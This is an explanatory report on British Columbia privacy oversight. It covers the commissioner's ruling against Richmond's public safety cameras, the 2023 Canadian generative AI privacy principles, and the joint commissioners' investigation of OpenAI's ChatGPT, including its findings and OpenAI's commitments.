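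The City of Richmond (2026) replied in a statement that its program was lawful and that the courts could now decide. Heed called the commissioner and BC's privacy law "out of touch" with society and policing. He said people are already on camera in malls, on highways and outside private homes, and police routinely ask the public for such footage after a serious crime. He thought the cameras could also help in nearby Surrey, where extortionists were targeting the South Asian community. Leader Spirit reported that Mayor Malcolm Brodie asked where the danger was, since "you're in a public place".

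Heed's main reassurance was that police would need a court order to see the footage. This is a stronger safeguard than many private camera owners offer, but it only limits access to the recordings. It doesn't address Harvey's objection that the city had no authority to make them. RED FM quoted OIPC BC as saying that an interest in criminal law enforcement is not enough and that a public body needs "a statutory mandate to enforce criminal laws". The RCMP has that mandate in Richmond.

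*BC Privacy Commissioner finds city's use of public surveillance cameras unlawful* (2026), from privacylawyer.ca, argues that the RCMP could have installed the same cameras itself, because most privacy statutes for public bodies give police room "wide enough to drive a truck through" when they collect information to enforce the law. Harvey was less sure. He saw a serious question whether continuous recording to gather evidence would be an unreasonable search under the Charter, but left it to the courts, so his ruling limits BC's cities without settling what their police may do. If the RCMP did take over the cameras, oversight would pass to the OPC, which cannot issue orders.

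### The court challenge

On January 26, 2026, Richmond's council voted to ask the Supreme Court of British Columbia to overturn the order and declare the program lawful.

OIPC BC's *Newsroom* listed no ruling as of November 25, 2026. In August 2026, OIPC BC's list of judicial reviews did not include Order F26-01, but that list is unreliable because its entry for the Clearview order still gave a court date from 2023. If the judge follows the BC courts' approach in the Clearview case, the main question will be whether Harvey's interpretation of FIPPA was reasonable.

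### Advice for other cities

Harvey wrote that the same analysis applies to a municipality with its own police department. Vancouver city staff had taken a similar view in 2018, advising against cameras in a nightlife district partly because the city probably could not meet FIPPA's requirements.

OIPC BC also updated its surveillance guidelines for public bodies in January 2026, and its *City of Richmond Public Safety Camera System Field Test* refers readers to them for how FIPPA applies to video and audio recording. Salmon Arm staff cited the guidelines when they told council that the city could not put up cameras to deter vandalism of Pride crosswalks, according to Castanet's *Security cameras to deter vandalism at Salmon Arm's Pride crosswalks not allowed*. They noted that identifying vandals would take high-definition video. This is clearer evidence of influence than anything in the Richmond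 case, but the guidelines came from OIPC BC alone and concern cameras in general.

### What Harvey asked of the province

The day before he issued the order, Harvey wrote to Diana Gibson, BC's minister of citizens' services, asking the government to regulate technologies that capture biometric information (body measurements such as faceprints) (Harvey, 2026, in *Investigation of City of Richmond's Public Safety Camera System*). He described an "untenable situation" in which companies and public bodies use highly invasive tools without enough oversight. OIPC BC had made a similar recommendation in 2023, after investigating facial recognition in Canadian Tire stores. It had also wanted PIPA to require organizations to notify the office about their use of biometric information.

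The law the commissioners proposed in 2022 would have covered only police, but it was much more specific than Harvey's request about what to allow and ban. His request covers businesses and public bodies of every kind, and in the Richmond report he said the law should also regulate the sale and installation of the equipment. Neither the letter nor the report says which uses should be legal.

It is also unclear whether such a law would have stopped Richmond's test. An ordinary high-definition camera records a face without measuring it, so that would depend on how legislators defined the capture of biometric information. The 2022 proposal would not have applied to the test, because Richmond is not a police force and did not use facial recognition.

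OIPC BC published the letter but has not published a reply from Gibson. Harvey issued a statement on proposed amendments to FIPPA in February 2026, and in June he was still calling for the province to modernize its laws.

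## The 2023 generative AI principles and the ChatGPT investigation

Generative AI systems learn to produce content by finding statistical patterns in very large collections of text, images or other data. Developers take much of this data from the web, including pages where people write about themselves and each other. The commissioners had already considered in the Clearview case whether a company may scrape what people post online. The same question arose with ChatGPT, which had several million users in Canada.

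In May 2023 the federal, BC, Alberta and Quebec offices began investigating OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On December 7, long before the investigation ended, all the commissioners published general advice in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023).

### The nine principles

The commissioners address two groups. Developers and providers build generative AI systems or put them on the market, and decide how to train them and what customers can do with them. Organizations using generative AI apply those systems in their own work, for example in a customer service chatbot. A company that further trains someone else's model on its own data belongs to the second group, and a company can belong to both. The advice covers public bodies as well as businesses.

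Most of the principles are familiar ones from Canadian privacy law:

1. **Legal authority and consent.** Have legal authority to handle personal information, and if that authority is consent, make sure it is meaningful.
2. **Appropriate purposes.** Handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would accept.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** Establish that the tool, and the personal information in it, are needed and worth the cost to privacy.
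4. **Openness.** Tell people what happens to their information and what the risks are.
5. **Accountability.** Take responsibility for following the law, and make the tool's outputs explainable.
6. **Individual access.** Let people see and correct their information.
7. **Limiting collection, use and disclosure.** Handle no more personal information than the stated purpose requires.
8. **Accuracy.** Keep personal information as accurate, complete and current as its use demands.
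9. **Safeguards.** Protect the information, including against attacks that extract training data from a model.

The commissioners consider inferring something about an identifiable person to be a collection of personal information. If an employer asks a chatbot whether a job applicant is likely to quit, the employer collects new personal information when it gets an answer, and needs legal authority to do so.

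The necessity and proportionality test is much like the one for police facial recognition. An organization should have evidence that a generative AI tool is more than "potentially useful", especially if the tool could significantly affect people.

The advice on training data conflicts most directly with industry practice. Under the principles, developers should not collect personal information indiscriminately, even from public web pages, on the grounds that a general-purpose system might be used for almost anything. They should publish the sources of their datasets and their legal authority for using them, and filter out personal information before training where possible.

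The commissioners also predicted three no-go zones, uses that they might come to treat as unacceptable whatever the safeguards:

- creating content for malicious purposes, such as intimate images of a real person without consent or a deepfake to get past an identity check
- using a chatbot to deliberately nudge people into revealing personal information they would otherwise have kept to themselves
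- generating and publishing false or defamatory information about someone

The commissioners described the listed uses as purposes, so a chatbot that invents a criminal record by mistake probably falls under the accuracy principle instead. They also said that there had been no ruling yet on such uses of generative AI, either in an investigation or in court, and that the list did not commit them to anything.

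The commissioners used "should" throughout the rest of the document, but warned that the law already requires many of the recommended steps, depending on the organization and the province. They did not mark which ones, so a company that ignores a recommendation cannot tell from the text whether it is breaking the law or just falling short of good practice. The principles also do not bind the commissioners in later cases.

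The commissioners said they might add to the advice as they learned more. In January 2026 OIPC BC released guidance on protecting patients' privacy when using AI scribes, software that drafts medical notes from a conversation with a patient. That October the commissioners jointly urged governments to legally require accountability systems for AI in health care, according to OIPC BC's *Canada’s federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026).

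### A letter to the BC government

McEvoy used the principles to press the provincial government on the day they came out. He, Human Rights Commissioner Kasari Govender and Ombudsperson Jay Chalke, whose office deals with unfair treatment by public bodies, sent a letter to Lisa Beare, then minister of citizens' services, titled *Urgent action needed on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC, 2023).

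The ministry had drafted its own principles for AI in the public service and was asking government employees for comments. The three officers welcomed the draft but wanted the ministry to consult the public too, and to consult each of their offices separately. They added that BC might need to reform its laws, since principles alone would not give people enforceable rules.

The officers recommended that the ministry consider the commissioners' principles when it wrote its standards for generative AI, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *BC independent oversight offices urge public consultation, legislative reform* (2023). They also cited a 2021 report in which Chalke and McEvoy had gone further, recommending that public bodies tell people when an AI system makes a decision about them and send an oversight body an assessment of every AI program's effects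 on fairness and privacy.

The ministry told the Prince George Citizen that it was reviewing the letter, including the request for public consultation. It is unclear how far the principles shaped the rules that public servants now follow. In April 2026 the ministry confirmed to The Tyee (2026) that government AI tools process personal information. It said the tools run in a closed environment and that the information is not used to train AI models. This policy fits the commissioners' advice against reusing prompts for other purposes, but a ministry could easily adopt it for ordinary security reasons. The policy also does not show whether the government checks that each tool is necessary, or lets people challenge a decision that a tool helped make.

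### How the four offices investigated ChatGPT

The investigation started with a complaint in April 2023, when one person told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. A month later, according to the OPC's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the OPC closed that complaint and the four offices opened a broader investigation on their own initiative. Staff interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco and tested ChatGPT in the OPC's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024.

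The offices published their findings on May 6, 2026. They had examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation began, and OpenAI had since retired both. The offices did not test later models, but they considered OpenAI's newer safeguards when they decided how to close the case.

OpenAI disputed the offices' jurisdiction, BC's in particular, saying it had no employees or establishment in Canada before it released ChatGPT there in November 2022. The offices replied that OpenAI handled the personal information of people in Canada and had a real and substantial connection to the country. Scassa, in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, was not surprised by this response, because courts in BC and Alberta had already backed the commissioners on jurisdiction in the Clearview cases.

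According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI trained the models in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. During pre-training, software split huge amounts of text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the models learned to predict the next token. More than 99% of the pre-training data came from scraping, and the rest came from licensed sources. During fine-tuning, OpenAI refined the models' behaviour with a selection of users' chats and material from human trainers.

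### What the offices found

The offices judged OpenAI under their privacy statutes and not the principles, but the two cover much of the same ground.

The offices accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose, which they had not accepted for Clearview's search engine, but they objected to the amount of personal information OpenAI collected. Social media and discussion forums contain details of people's health problems and political views, rumours about others, and information about children. OpenAI had removed duplicates, some types of website and content that violated its policies, but the offices thought this was not enough. They had no such objection to its use of chats, partly because the company had separated the chats from users' accounts and run them through a filter.

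OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent, which a company infers from the circumstances without asking. The federal, BC and Alberta offices said a company generally needs express consent if the information is likely to be sensitive or people would not expect the use. Someone who described an illness on a forum in 2015 could hardly have expected a company to train a language model on it. OpenAI did not specifically claim the exception for "publicly available" information, and the offices said its sources were too varied for the exception to apply.

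The three offices also wanted OpenAI to get express consent to train on users' chats, since many users did not realize this happened or that human trainers might read what they wrote. Quebec's law works differently, but its regulator also found that OpenAI had not properly informed users of the free web version.

OpenAI's privacy pages were easy to find and in plain language, but the federal, BC and Alberta offices found them inadequate on openness because a reader would not necessarily learn that a blog or forum post could become training data.

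A language model generates text by predicting likely words, so its statements can be false. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as math and history, but had not assessed the general accuracy of their output about individuals. Its warnings about accuracy were not prominent, and GPT-3.5 gave no sources that a user could check. The federal, BC and Alberta offices all found violations, but BC's finding was narrower. Under BC's PIPA, OpenAI was at fault only where someone used an output to make a decision affecting the person it described, or where the output was disclosed to another organization. For example, an invented criminal record would count if a landlord rejected a tenant because of it, but might not if a neighbour merely read it.

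ChatGPT users could download their account data, but the files were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. Personal information in the training data was harder to get. OpenAI gave access only if it could verify that the information was uniquely the requester's, so a person with a common name might learn only that the name appeared somewhere in the data.

OpenAI said it could not yet remove particular facts from a trained model. It responded to verified deletion requests by blocking the details from ChatGPT's answers and filtering them out of future training, and it could also block errors that it was unable to correct. The offices called OpenAI's approach to corrections pragmatic, but the approach did little for people whose information OpenAI could not verify. The sixth principle recommends that people be able to correct information in a model, and blocking certain answers only partly achieves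 this.

**Accountability.** OpenAI released ChatGPT before it had measured the accuracy of personal information in the outputs or finished a policy on how long to keep data. The offices quoted an OpenAI cofounder who told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that "our biggest concern was around factuality". The company released ChatGPT after limited tests suggested that its models were somewhat more factual and safe than others already available.

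### OpenAI's changes and promises

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but changed several practices during the investigation. The most important change for people who have never used ChatGPT is a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in scraped and licensed data before pre-training. OpenAI also added web search so users can check sources, and began publishing assessments of how accurate its models are about people. It now has formal retention rules.

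The company made further commitments with deadlines:

| Due in 2026 | Commitment |
|---|---|
| May 6 | Publish a bilingual blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices |
| August 6 | Explain its training sources more fully, and warn people who use ChatGPT without signing in that it may review their chats and train models on them |
| November 6 | Make data exports easier to read, report on its controls over retired datasets, and test a safeguard that stops ChatGPT from naming the young relatives of public figures or giving their birth dates |

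The last item is a promise to test the safeguard, and OpenAI did not undertake to keep it.

OpenAI also agreed to send the offices quarterly reports, with evidence, until it had met every commitment. As of November 25, 2026, OIPC BC's newsroom had no announcement about whether the company had met the August or November deadlines. The commitments do not require OpenAI to publish its reports, so outsiders have little information about its compliance.

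A separate OIPC BC investigation concerns the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, BC. The office ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Why the offices reached different outcomes

The OPC called the ChatGPT case "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but the OPC would accept its changes as a solution if it kept its promises. BC and Alberta called it unresolved. Quebec considered it conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability, but unresolved on consent and retention.

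The OPC gave several reasons for its more favourable conclusion. OpenAI had retired the old models, and its filter would greatly reduce the personal information in new training data. The public also knew more about AI than in 2022, which had changed what people could reasonably expect companies to do with their posts.

This last reason is the most debatable. If consent depends on what people expect, a practice that began without valid consent can become easier to defend once it is widely known. Public awareness also does little for people who wrote their posts years before ChatGPT existed. However, the OPC did not rely on public awareness alone, as it also expected OpenAI's new notices to inform people further.

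The BC and Alberta commissioners said their statutes are more specific than PIPEDA and leave less room for interpretation. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it. BC's PIPA allows implicit consent mainly when a person voluntarily gives an organization information for an obvious purpose, or gets a notice and a reasonable chance to decline. People who post on a forum are not giving their information to OpenAI, and the company has no practical way to notify all of them. The filter helps but does not remove all personal information, and PIPA requires consent for what is left.

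After this finding, OIPC BC joined the other offices in making recommendations and monitoring the results, though it could have issued an order, as it did with Clearview. As of late November, its newsroom listed no order about ChatGPT's training data. An order that strictly enforced the consent requirement might have led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from BC, even though the office accepted the reason for building it.

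### Harvey's case for changing PIPA

According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *OpenAI Investigation Report of Findings*, OpenAI could carry out every recommendation and still violate PIPA, because the Act is "fundamentally incompatible with how large language models work". This is a little too broad, because the conflict comes from training on scraped personal information. A developer could avoid it by using only text that contains no personal information or that it has consent to use. But scraping is common in the industry, so the problem extends well beyond OpenAI.

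Harvey wrote to Gibson, the minister of citizens' services, on May 5, the day before the findings came out, and urged the province to start reforming the law. He made the case publicly in the Vancouver Sun's *We need a new social contract for the Information Age* (2026). He argued that consent should remain the starting point, but that where it is not feasible or appropriate, the law should offer other grounds for using personal information, with strong safeguards. He also wanted stronger independent oversight and meaningful fines.

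Such a law could permit more than PIPA does and be harder to ignore. Harvey did not say whether the new legal grounds should cover scraping for AI training, or on what conditions. Whether a company like OpenAI could comply would depend on those details.

*To build trust in the Information Age* (Harvey, Kim and Boivin, 2026) says federal Bill C-36 contains changes that BC's commissioners have long wanted for PIPA. The bill would add exceptions to consent, a right to demand deletion, and penalties, and it would require organizations to tell people when AI is making decisions about them. But C-36 would reform federal privacy law, so BC would still have to amend PIPA.

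The bill would also move responsibility for private-sector privacy from the OPC to a Digital Safety Commission. David Loukidelis, BC's commissioner from 1999 to 2010, criticized this change as needlessly risky in *Episode 275* of the digital policy podcast Law Bytes. If Parliament passes the bill in this form, OIPC BC will need a new federal partner for its next investigation of this kind.

In February 2026, after the government worked with him on changes to FIPPA, Harvey said in a statement from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC that he was "encouraged by the approach" and looked forward to discussing private-sector privacy and AI regulation. The office's newsroom lists his May letter but no reply from Gibson. That is weak evidence that she did not answer, since the page mainly carries the office's own documents.

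The New Democratic government Harvey wrote to has since lost power. BC's Conservatives were preparing to take over in November 2026, with Lorne Doerkson as premier-designate, according to FIPA's *2026 New Provincial Government*. In opposition, a Conservative member had asked what consent and independent oversight would apply when the government shares personal information to deliver services, but those questions were about public bodies, not companies.
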